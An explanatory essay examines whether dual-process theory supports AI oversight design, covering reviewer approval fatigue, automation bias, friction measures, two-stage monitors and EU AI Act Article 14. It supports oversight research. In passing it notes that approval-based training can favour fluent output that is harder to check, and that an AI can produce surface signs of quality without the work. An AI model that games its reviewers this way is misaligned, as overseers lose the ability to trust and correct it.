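# Does the contested science of dual-process cognition support its use in AI oversight design?

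## What dual-process theory says and how AI oversight uses it

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories in which human judgment comes from two kinds of processing, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate, popularly known as System 1 and System 2. The theory now appears regularly in work on human oversight of AI, where people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Designers use it to explain why reviewers accept bad output and to justify interfaces that make reviewers stop and think. Psychologists dispute the theory, and some of the findings popularly tied to it have failed to replicate. How much that matters for oversight depends on which parts of the theory a design relies on.

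### The bat-and-ball problem and the theory behind it

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat, which costs $1.00 more, would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20, not $1.10. If *b* is the price of the ball, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. The problem interests psychologists because most adults who get it wrong could do the calculation.

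Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick first discussed the problem in 2002, according to *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*. Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes their explanation of the error, which is that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for a ball. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) then included the problem in a three-question test of how well people resist reporting the first response that comes to mind. UBC Sauder's catalogue entry, *Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT)*, describes the test in the theory's terms, as a measure of whether someone can suppress a "system 1" wrong answer in favour of a "system 2" right one.

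Dual-process theory is older than the bat-and-ball problem. William James distinguished associative thought from true reasoning in the nineteenth century. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans, two British psychologists of reasoning, proposed one of the first modern versions in the mid-1970s, in a paper called "Dual Processes in Reasoning?". Later versions gave the two kinds of thinking different names. Evans called them heuristic and analytic processes, Steven Sloman called them associative and rule-based, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2. Kahneman popularized those labels in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which presents the bat-and-ball problem early on.

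Some theorists now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because "system" suggests two separate mechanisms in the head. Evans and Stanovich (2013) use those terms in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* and complain that critics attack dual-process theories as a category, as though one generic version existed. The complaint is fair as a description of the field. De Neys (2023) reports in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that psychologists and others have applied the idea to moral judgment, cooperation, medical diagnosis, belief in fake news and many other topics, and that it has inspired policy advice on subjects as different as economic development and the coronavirus pandemic.

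The version that matters most for oversight is the default-interventionist account, which Evans and Stanovich favour and which De Neys also attributes to Kahneman. It runs in sequence:

1. A problem cues a fast answer, without effort.
2. That answer stands by default.
3. Slow thinking may step in, at a cost in time and effort, and change the answer.
4. People tend to avoid the effort, so in most cases step 3 never happens or never finishes, and the fast answer becomes the final one.

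On this account, someone who writes "10 cents" stopped at step 2, while someone who writes "5 cents" also thought of 10 cents but was able and motivated to doubt it and work out the sum. In rival dual-process accounts, both kinds of thinking run side by side from the start.

De Neys gives another example with the same structure. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, yet people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. The same shortcut would give the right answer if the two trays held equal numbers of white marbles. On this account, fast thinking can be right, as when educated adults know at once what half of $100 is. But when a quick, attractive answer conflicts with a rule of logic or arithmetic, the account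 predicts that only people who deliberate will get the answer right.

Dual-process theory appeals to people who worry about AI because a recommendation on a screen gives the reviewer an attractive answer without any effort. If that answer is wrong, someone has to question it.

### The human reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, give the fullest recent statement of that worry in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps with little direct human involvement, choosing tools, editing files or running code as they go. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that overseeing these systems erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

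The argument starts with the demands on the user, who usually also supervises the agent and must judge whether each proposed step is accurate and safe while pursuing their own task. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can properly read them. It also asks for permission repeatedly, and users who keep approving stop looking closely at what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Two biases add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment, and anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation they see before forming a view.

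Mitchell and colleagues draw on dual-process theory when they write that people reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and that the critical analysis needed for oversight belongs to slow reasoning. Routine decisions favour fast reasoning, and early evidence suggests to them that it already dominates when developers work with coding agents. People do not easily switch between the two in the middle of a task, so the system has to help them do it.

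The argument depends heavily on the claim about switching, and some of the support for that claim is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite four works for it, including two that are not about people supervising software: a study of cognitive reflection tests in medical students and a model of how stress pushes people from deliberation towards intuition.

Mitchell and colleagues then turn from single decisions to the longer run. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. They also describe a feedback loop specific to AI. Developers often train and evaluate models on user approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training on those approvals can favour confident, easily skimmed output, which is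 even harder to review well.

Their remedy is an inventory of measures in six groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's; reviewers choose whether and when to see its output; short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind; explicit verification before a consequential step |
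| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of a whole unit of work at once; automated checks of properties that need no judgment; interfaces that direct attention |
| Behavioral monitoring | Tracking of review times, of how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and of whether they ask for more information as stakes rise; planted errors ("canaries"); checks on whether the agent's style shifts as reviewers tire; audits of past decisions |
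| Training and exercises | Regular practice at the task without AI; training in sceptical reading of AI output; training in noticing one's own flagging attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work; shifts that share long or high-stakes work among several people |
| Role design | Overseers with the expertise to judge the output; overseers who do not benefit from its approval; no productivity targets that discourage scrutiny |

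Strategic friction is the group closest to dual-process theory. It includes cognitive forcing functions, which are steps built into a task to make a person think before accepting an answer. Researchers have also tested these in experiments on AI advice. Other entries have little to do with how people think. For example, an organisation can separate the overseer from the person who profits from approval without holding any theory of reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues say that breaks, rotations, role separation, canaries and audits do not rely on the overseer's judgment in the moment, so they keep working when that judgment declines.

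They acknowledge several drawbacks. Tracking reviewers' behavior is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to evaluate performance. Any such measure also becomes less useful once people change their behavior to score well on it. Users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, that is, accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often as part of a long plan already under way.

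### Automated monitors

Engineers also use the theory to design AI systems. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British behavioural-science consultancy, reports in *Augment AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) that dozens of studies on advanced AI use dual-process theories as a guide, often explicitly. One example is SOFAI, in which a controller chooses between "fast" and "slow" problem-solvers. The consultancy suggests that AI developers draw ideas from human cognition but warns against copying its structure.

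Those designs are for AI in general. Their counterpart in oversight is the two-stage monitor. A fast test that uses few resources screens everything an AI system does, and a slower test that uses more examines whatever the first one flags.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Rules on oversight draw on the same stock of ideas, though less openly. The EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 4, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

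- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay alert to the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency that the text names as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene or halt it, for instance with a stop button.

The point about automation bias applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The phrase "automatically relying" is close to the default-interventionist picture, in which an answer stands because nobody has questioned it, though the article doesn't mention System 1 or System 2.

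Article 14 creates a duty to enable awareness of the bias, but it sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong output and prescribes no particular remedy, such as friction or breaks. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

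None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, the chapter sections that include Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

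### Five assumptions

An oversight design can borrow a little of dual-process theory or a great deal. Five separate claims are available to it.

1. **There are two distinct kinds of thinking.** On the rival view, the unimodel, intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on the same kind of process and differ only by degree.
2. **The slow kind corrects the fast kind's errors.** Someone who stops to think about the bat and ball will tend to move from 10 cents to 5, and a reviewer who stops to think will tend to catch the bad output.
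3. **Something reliably signals when to switch.** Nobody can deliberate about everything, so a person needs some cue that this answer, unlike the last fifty, deserves a second look. De Neys points out that outside feedback sometimes gives the cue, but that people often have to manage without it.
4. **An outside prompt can cause the switch.** A question on the screen, a delay or a warning gets people to deliberate who otherwise would not have done so.
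5. **The capacity for slow thinking runs down with use.** The best-known form of this claim is ego depletion, on which using self-control draws down a limited resource and so weakens later self-control.

Mitchell and colleagues touch on all five. They state the first outright and tie the second to it by calling slow thinking necessary for critical analysis. They question the third by doubting that reviewers will switch to slow thinking unaided, and they rely on prompts and friction to compensate. They argue for breaks and shifts because of fatigue, which they treat as physiologically inevitable. Each measure they recommend depends on much less than this when taken alone, as does each of the other uses.

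| Use | 1. Two kinds | 2. Slow corrects fast | 3. Reliable signal | 4. Prompt works | 5. Capacity runs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction for human reviewers | Helpful, not needed | Needed | Not needed if the interface picks the moment | Needed | Not needed |
| Breaks, rotations and shifts | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in some form |
| Two-stage monitors | True by construction | Needed, of the slower test | Needed, of the fast test's flags | Not needed | Not needed |
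| Article 14's awareness duty | Not needed | Needed if awareness is to reduce errors | Needed, since overseers must notice their own over-reliance | Needed, since information about the bias must change what they do | Not needed |

Friction could work even if deliberation were just more of the same thinking, as long as more of it gives better answers. Breaks require only that reviewers do worse as a session goes on, whether because their self-control runs down or because they get bored or tired. For a two-stage monitor, the assumptions are about two pieces of software, so engineers can measure how often the fast test misses something and how often the slow test is right. Neither rate can be determined from findings about human reasoning.

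Psychologists often report evidence on such claims as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The strongest check on a reported effect is a preregistered multi-laboratory replication, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiment after registering their methods and planned analysis. The pooled sample is large, and researchers can't switch to a more favorable analysis after seeing the results.

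## Theoretical arguments for and against two kinds of thinking

Psychologists who reject dual-process theory accept that some judgments are immediate and others take effort, but they don't think this reflects two distinct kinds of thinking. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued this in their 2009 paper *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, and later critics built on it. If these critics are right, there aren't two distinct kinds of thinking, and the assumption that the slow kind corrects the fast kind's errors needs restating.

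### Three objections from Keren and Schul

Theorists have often described the two kinds of thinking with a list of paired features. On a typical list, fast thinking is associative, unconscious, effortless, error-prone and heuristic, meaning it uses rules of thumb. Slow thinking is rule-based, conscious, effortful, rational and analytic. Keren and Schul objected that these features vary by degree, that they don't reliably occur together, and that the two supposed systems don't meet the criterion of working independently of each other.

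Speed varies by degree, which makes it hard to use as a dividing line between two types of thinking. A reviewer may approve an agent's step after two, nine or forty seconds, and the theory doesn't specify where fast thinking ends. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, add that theorists who accept that such features are continuous still have to choose a meaningful cut-off for each one, and that nobody had seriously tried. Evans and Stanovich reply that critics confuse types of thinking with modes, their word for styles of slow thinking. People can work through a problem carefully, casually or anywhere in between, and personality questionnaires measure how much effort someone habitually makes. In their view, all of that variation lies within slow thinking and doesn't affect its boundary with fast thinking. This reply works only if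 they define the boundary by something other than speed or effort.

The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* accepts a version of the distinction, but one of its examples supports the objection about independence. Few people can produce 17 × 24 at once, but for many, 10 × 24 = 240 comes almost automatically. They can hold that figure in mind while they work out 7 × 24 = 168, then add the two to get 408. The essay concludes that slow thinking is largely a way of chaining fast steps together. Working memory, the limited store that holds information for immediate use, carries the result of one step to the next.

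On that view, slow thinking can't happen without fast thinking, so Keren and Schul are right that there aren't two self-contained systems. Judgments that need working memory may still differ from those that don't.

### Sixty-four combinations

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer expressed the objection about features occurring together as a count of possible combinations. Six features with two possible values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If a theory holds that the features always go together, only two of those combinations should occur, one with all six fast values and one with all six slow values, and the other 62 should not.

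Each feature added to the list makes the claim bolder, because *n* two-valued features can combine in 2ⁿ ways and the theory allows at most two of them. With three features, it allows two of eight combinations. With six, if the features were unrelated and both values of each were equally common, only about 3% of judgments (2/64) would fit the theory by chance.

One well-established case in any of the 62 forbidden cells is enough to refute the strict theory, and a visual illusion that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe looks like one. Dots shaded in their upper half look like hollows, dots shaded in their lower half look like bumps, and turning the page upside down swaps the two. The brain assumes that light comes from a single source above, so it applies the simple rule that a dot shaded in its upper part recedes. The inference is quick, unconscious and effortless, yet it follows a rule.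 It is also usually right in the three-dimensional world where the rule developed.

Evans and Stanovich call the count a straw man. They point out that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer name no theorist who claims perfect alignment, and that probably no theory in psychology could pass such a test. Evans and Stanovich make the weaker prediction that some features will go together strongly under particular conditions. On the grid, most cases would then fall in two cells, with a few scattered across the rest.

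That is a fair reply to the arithmetic, because the count measures how much the strict theory claims and can't show how real judgments are distributed over the 64 cells. But if, as the reply holds, the features only tend to go together, an observer who sees one can't safely infer the others.

### The unimodel

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose a rival theory, the unimodel, which starts from the premise that every judgment applies an if-then rule linking certain cues to a certain judgment. The reasoning takes the form of a syllogism. For example, someone who believes that experts are right and notices that a speaker is an expert concludes that the speaker is right. The link can be probabilistic, and the person need not be aware of the rule but must represent it mentally. Someone who gets out of bed because the alarm has sounded is following a rule in this sense, but a falling apple is not,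 because it conforms to Newton's laws without representing them.

People can apply the same rule quickly or deliberately. Under the recognition heuristic, a person who recognizes only one of two options infers that it ranks higher on the quality being judged. A casual fan asked which of two tennis players will win may lean towards the familiar name without knowing why. A forecaster can also adopt the rule on purpose. In studies that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite, deliberate reliance on name recognition alone predicted the winners of men's singles matches at Wimbledon at least as well as the official world rankings and Wimbledon's expert seedings. The rule works here because stronger players tend to be better known.

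Ball players and sailors both rely on the rule that they will meet a moving object if their angle of gaze to it stays constant. An outfielder catches a high ball by adjusting running speed to keep the angle constant, usually without being able to explain the method. Instructors teach sailors to apply the rule deliberately, by watching another boat and changing course if the angle stays constant, to avoid a collision.

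If the rules can be the same, psychologists have to explain why a person uses one rule rather than another. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose two steps:

1. The task and the person's memory narrow the options. Someone who knows only one of the tennis players can use recognition. Someone who knows both can't, but may go by which name came to mind faster or by facts about the players.
2. The person then selects from what remains. The choice depends on how hard each rule is to apply in the circumstances, how much attention and motivation the person can spare, and how well the rule seems to suit the task.

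People with little attention to spare can use only rules that are easy to apply. If they have plenty, they can consider harder rules too, but may well still pick an easy one because it seems to fit best.

Experiments by Kruglanski and colleagues support this account by changing how hard a rule is to apply. In many persuasion studies, a single line of text identified a speaker as an expert, and participants relied on expertise mainly when they were distracted or unmotivated. That made "experts are right" look like a rule for fast thinking. When Kruglanski's group instead put the evidence of expertise in a long CV, participants relied on it mainly when they had ample attention and motivation.

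The reverse was true of a rule that theorists usually assign to slow thinking, the use of base rates (the overall frequencies of things in a population). Participants used base rates even under mental load when the experimenters stated them simply, and needed spare attention only when they had to combine figures from several subgroups. How easily people could access the information determined how much attention each rule required.

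The last part of the unimodel concerns accuracy. A rule is ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it, and neither effort nor complexity guarantees a fit. Tallying, for example, counts the cues in favour of an answer and ignores how much each one matters. Across 20 studies, it predicted more accurately on average than multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue. Regression can fit noise when it estimates many weights from limited data, and tallying avoids this. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer do not claim that tallying is always more accurate, but they want researchers to work out where it is.

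People also seem to learn which rule suits an environment. One simple rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative cue that separates them and ignores the other cues. When some cues were much more informative than others, the share of judgments consistent with take-the-best rose from 28% to 71% over the course of an experiment. When the cues were about equally informative, it fell to 12%.

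More thought sometimes makes performance worse. Experienced handball players judged a game scene better when they had no time to think than when they could inspect it for 45 seconds. Experienced golfers played worse when told to attend to the movements of their swing, although the same instruction helped novices. These players had years of practice, and someone reading unfamiliar AI-written code may be more like a novice. The findings still rule out a general law that slow thinking improves on fast thinking. According to the unimodel, extra thought helps when it gives a person access to a rule that fits the problem better.

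Evans and Stanovich agree that both kinds of thinking follow rules, but they deny that this shows there is only one mechanism, since any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Their logic is right, because very different mechanisms can apply the same rules, as a clerk and a pocket calculator do when they add. The experiments that made easy rules hard and hard rules easy are a bigger problem for dual-process theory, because they show that a rule's content doesn't determine how much effort it takes to use. Evans and Stanovich can accommodate these results, but only by giving up the idea that rules of thumb belong to one kind of thinking and statistics to the other.

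### Belief bias as a test case

Both sides cite the same experiment as support. In 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. In one problem, the premises were that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes.

It doesn't. The premises imply that some cigarettes aren't addictive, but they leave open the possibility that every addictive thing is a cigarette. Yet 71% of answers accepted the conclusion, which happens to be true in the real world. This is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans and Stanovich give the acceptance rates for all four kinds of problem, combined over three experiments:

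| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

Logic and belief both affect whether people accept an argument. Validity raised acceptance by 18 percentage points when the conclusion was believable, from 71% to 89%, and by 46 points when it was unbelievable. Believability had its largest effect on invalid arguments, where it raised acceptance by 61 points.

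Dual-process theorists read the pattern as a conflict between fast, belief-based thinking and slow, logical thinking. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer read it as a conflict between two rules, one supplied by the experimenter and one drawn from the participant's knowledge of the world. Evans and Stanovich concede that conflict alone shows only two sources of influence, not two kinds of process. Their case rests on the finding that belief bias grows and logical accuracy falls when people have less time or must hold something else in memory. If those conditions merely made the task harder, participants should guess more, and both belief and logic should have less influence on their answers.

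This rules out random guessing but is much weaker evidence against the unimodel, which holds that people short of attention drop the hard rule and keep the easy one. Evans and Stanovich anticipate that answer and find it implausible. They note that most people who solve such a problem can explain their reasoning, but say they know of no participant who has ever given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer. They also cite brain imaging, in which different regions are active when people answer from belief and when they answer from logic, and the finding that reasoning ability correlates much more strongly with logical answers than with intuitive ones.

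None of this is decisive. A person may be unable to report an easy, well-practised rule, and two rules that draw on different knowledge could engage different parts of the brain. *A Case Study* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, argues that the evidence fits differences of degree as well as differences of kind. Dewey suggests it is more useful to ask whether thinking carries out one type of algorithm or two. Researchers can then test this experimentally by building the competing models and fitting them to data.

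### The narrower theory

Evans and Stanovich defend much less than the list of paired features. They define Type 2 processing, their term for slow thinking, as processing that requires working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Someone who wonders whether a thrown stone would knock an apple out of a tree can picture the apple falling and still know that it is on the branch. They define Type 1 processing by its autonomy, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no controlled attention. It covers a mix of processes, including some emotional responses, learned associations and skills that practice has made automatic.

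Speed, consciousness and accuracy are only correlates of the two types on this definition. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to believe that Type 1 processing causes all bad thinking and that Type 2 processing necessarily leads to correct answers. A person can carefully apply the wrong rule, for example. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes Evans's argument that reasoning experiments favour slow thinking because they give abstract, novel problems to people without relevant expertise. By contrast, a sports fan may predict results quite well without reflection.

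How well fast thinking works therefore depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when people have learned useful cues through practice and nobody is exploiting their reliance on those cues. An environment is hostile when no practised cue is useful, or when others have arranged the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. This view is very close to ecological rationality, so the two camps disagree less about the accuracy of fast thinking than the titles of their papers suggest.

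*Only One?* (2013), another commentary on the same paper, argues that Evans and Stanovich bring back distinctions they had earlier rejected, and end up with a default-interventionist model that resembles the unimodel they oppose. The two theories do resemble each other in the behavior they describe. Both allow a person to keep an easy answer when attention is limited, and to replace it by using a harder procedure when they have the means and the motivation.

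The definition also reopens the objection that the two types differ only in degree. Evans and Stanovich write at one point that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, but minimal demands differ from larger ones only in degree. To keep a difference of kind, they need a sharp line between processes that use working memory and processes that don't, or they must rely on decoupling to supply one. De Neys instead objects to the assumption in such accounts that intuition cannot produce certain correct answers.

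### Melnikoff and Bargh on the two-type classification

In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh called for an end to the division of thinking into two kinds. They focused on the usual claim that slow thinking is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, while fast thinking is the opposite on all four. They argued that nobody had ever tested whether these features go together, and that many ordinary activities combine features of both kinds.

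*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* reports several of their examples. A skilled typist doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without meaning to. The answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem is uncontrollable, in that researchers have found no way in experiments to make people think of another figure first. But it is also intentional, since it occurs only to someone trying to solve the problem. Similarly, the false impression that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter is hard to resist, but it arises only when someone sets out to compare the two. Even a single feature can apply to one part of a process and not another, as when a person is conscious of making a decision but unaware of something that influenced it.

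These examples damage any theory that says the four features occur together. They don't show how common mixtures of the features are, and Melnikoff and Bargh had no more data on that than the theorists they criticized. But only the theorists' argument depended on the features being correlated.

In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues (2018) replied that the criticism did not apply to current dual-process theories. They argued that such a theory needs only one dichotomy, and that contemporary theorists had explicitly rejected the assumption that a whole list of features occur together. They granted that many researchers, some dual-process theorists and experts in public policy still make that assumption.

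Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a theory with one defining feature, unconnected to speed, effort, awareness or error, couldn't predict anything. They also quoted later papers by members of the group that still described Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and unconscious. These quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a theorist can call a process typically fast without making speed part of its definition. The objection about prediction is much harder to answer. Mugg (2016), in *The dual-process turn*, had already argued that a single distinction can't provide the explanations the theory needs, so its defenders must return to the old list of features whenever they explain something.

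Evans and Stanovich had answered a similar complaint in 2013, writing in *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing* that the broad framework isn't supposed to yield testable predictions, which come from models of particular tasks. That is a legitimate way to run a research programme. A model of belief bias can predict that mental load will increase the bias, and an experiment can prove the model wrong. But their answer gives little help to someone who wants to apply the theory in a new setting, because the framework makes no prediction there until someone builds and tests a model of the new task.

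Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) still conclude, in *Hoist by its own petard*, that nobody has explained how the two systems work because the systems do not exist. They are more convincing than the defenders of two systems with bundled features, a position Evans and Stanovich had largely abandoned before the criticism began. Their case is weaker against a distinction between thinking that depends on working memory and thinking that doesn't. That distinction can be useful as long as its defenders also state, for each task, what it correlates with.

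### What is left for oversight design

Oversight designers tend to use the version of dual-process theory that its leading theorists now reject. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, tie speed to automaticity and assign critical analysis to slow thinking. The table compares four ideas a designer might take from that version with what each theory supports.

| Idea | Feature-list version | Evans and Stanovich | Unimodel |
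|---|---|---|---|
| Busy reviewers fall back on easy cues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A quick approval shows that the reviewer didn't think | Yes | No, speed is only a correlate | No, a well-practised rule is quick |
| Slowing down improves decisions | Yes | If the easy cues mislead and the reviewer has the ability and motivation to do better | If it brings a better-fitting rule within reach |
| An expert's snap judgment needs a slower check | Yes | Not where practised cues are reliable | Not where the rule fits the task |

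The idea about busy reviewers holds under any of the theories, and it is the one designers need to explain why people approve bad output. But an organisation that tracks review times can't safely infer that a quick approval was careless. An experienced reviewer may recognize a harmless command at a glance, while a tired one may stare at a dangerous command for a minute and approve it. An organisation can't tell from the theories whether quick approvals are careless, but it can test this by planting errors and checking whether fast reviewers miss more of them.

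The case for slowing reviewers down depends on certain conditions, and AI review meets some of them. Much AI output is new to the person checking it, and training on user approval may make bad output look good. Such an environment is hostile in Evans and Stanovich's sense, even though nobody designed it to deceive, and they expect fast judgments to go wrong there.

But Evans and Stanovich divide correction into two steps, overriding the first answer and then replacing it with a better one. A delay or a confirmation box can at most help with the override. To replace the answer, a reviewer needs relevant knowledge, access to the evidence and a reason to make the effort. In one study they cite, even people of higher cognitive ability suppressed belief bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. This suggests that a prompt that names the check to perform is more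 likely to work than one that asks the reviewer to confirm.

The unimodel suggests making evidence easier to read instead, which would not require the reviewer to switch to another kind of thinking. In the base-rate experiments, participants who had little attention to spare still used good evidence when it was simple to read. Someone supervising a coding agent might therefore be shown a single line stating that a command will delete files outside the project, rather than a long log from which a careful reader could work that out. Kruglanski and his co-workers didn't study people checking AI output, so a designer would have to test the idea.

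## Reasoning experiments and computational models

The default-interventionist account predicts that when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, people who get it right think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out in *Fast logic?* that there was little direct evidence for this. Right answers to such problems take longer than wrong ones, and time pressure lowers accuracy, as it does with belief bias. But someone could work slowly towards the right answer without considering the wrong one. Frederick reported, based on people's comments and scribbles in the margin, that those who solved the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test had often considered the wrong answer first, but he gave no figures.

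### The two-response test

In a two-response test, people read a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, as fast as they can. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. In early versions, people rarely changed their answers, which suggested that those who were right at the end had been right at the start. But these versions did not prevent people from thinking carefully before their first answer.

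Bago and De Neys tried to rule that out in four experiments. The first only told people to be quick. The second set a tight deadline, the third gave people something to memorize while they answered, and the fourth did both. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical combined procedure. A person memorizes a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, answers the problem within three seconds, and then picks the pattern from four alternatives. The researchers chose three seconds because their earlier tests showed that people needed about that long just to read the problem and click.

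One of the problems concerns an event whose guests are 995 IT technicians and five boxers. All you know about one guest is that the person is strong. Is this guest more likely to be a boxer or a technician? A technician is more likely, although the stereotype suggests a boxer. Even if every boxer is strong and only one technician in ten is, the event has about 100 strong technicians and five strong boxers.

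Four patterns of answers are possible.

| First answer | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing corrected the first answer |
| Wrong | Right | Slow thinking corrected it |
| Right | Right | There was nothing to correct |
| Right | Wrong | Further thought made things worse |

Under the default-interventionist account, nearly everyone should fall in the first two rows. Bago and De Neys frequently found people in the third, who gave the right answer quickly and with high confidence. The results hardly differed between the four experiments. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) then applied the test to the bat-and-ball problem in seven further studies, and again people who were right after deliberation had often been right at once. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarizes this research as showing that the "vast majority" of analytical answers given after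 rethinking had already been given as first answers. According to De Neys, the same pattern appears when people judge moral dilemmas or decide how much money to share.

Most people who end up right can have been right at first even when most first answers are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people out of 100 are wrong both times, 30 are right both times and 10 correct themselves. Three-quarters of those who end up right were right at first (30 out of 40), but 60 of the 100 never reach the right answer. The test measures the share of correct final answers that were already correct at first, and a high share is compatible with a great deal of bias.

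Deliberation still helps a little. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted people's ability to deliberate on a wide range of classic problems and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* reports two versions of the two-response test with about 200 people each. Final answers contained fewer errors than first answers, with a small effect size of 0.26 in both versions. In one version, the final answers were about as accurate as those of a comparison group. In the other they were less accurate, so reconsidering didn't fully make up for a rushed first answer.

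The assumption that slow thinking corrects fast thinking is therefore only partly supported. Only giving reviewers more time should correct some wrong first answers, but probably not most of them. Prior knowledge seems to matter more. However, the experiments used short puzzles about arithmetic, logic and proportion, and educated adults have met the principles at school. A reviewer checking an unfamiliar codebase has had no such preparation and may need to deliberate more often than these experiments suggest.

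### Whether the early answers are intuitive

Supporters of the traditional account could reply that people managed to deliberate a little before the deadline. De Neys answers that these supporters relied on the same deadlines and memory tasks when they argued that right answers need deliberation, so they can't easily dismiss the method now. He adds that when researchers shortened the deadline or made the memory task harder, the results typically stayed the same. But he concedes that these experiments can never settle the matter. The theory sets no cut-off between fast and slow thinking, so a defender can always say that the conditions weren't strict enough.

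Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023) raise a different objection in *Illusory intuitions*. They argue that the early answers are not really logical intuitions, because people may respond to a surface feature that usually accompanies a valid conclusion rather than to validity itself. In the guest problem, for example, someone could choose the technician simply because 995 is much bigger than five. Choosing the bigger number gives the right answer there, but with the two trays of marbles it leads people to choose the large tray, which is wrong.

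De Neys accepts that fast thinking may calculate a stand-in for logic. He claims only that fast and slow thinking can reach the same answer, which may be enough for a psychologist who wants to explain what starts deliberation. This is less reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer who relies on a surface feature, plausibly tidy formatting or a confident explanation, will be right only as long as the feature accompanies good work. An AI system can produce the feature without the good work.

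In one of the two-response studies, people who answered correctly after deliberating could usually justify their answer, but those who answered correctly at once often struggled to. So if an organisation needs approvals to be justified as well as correct, deliberation is useful even when it changes nobody's verdict.

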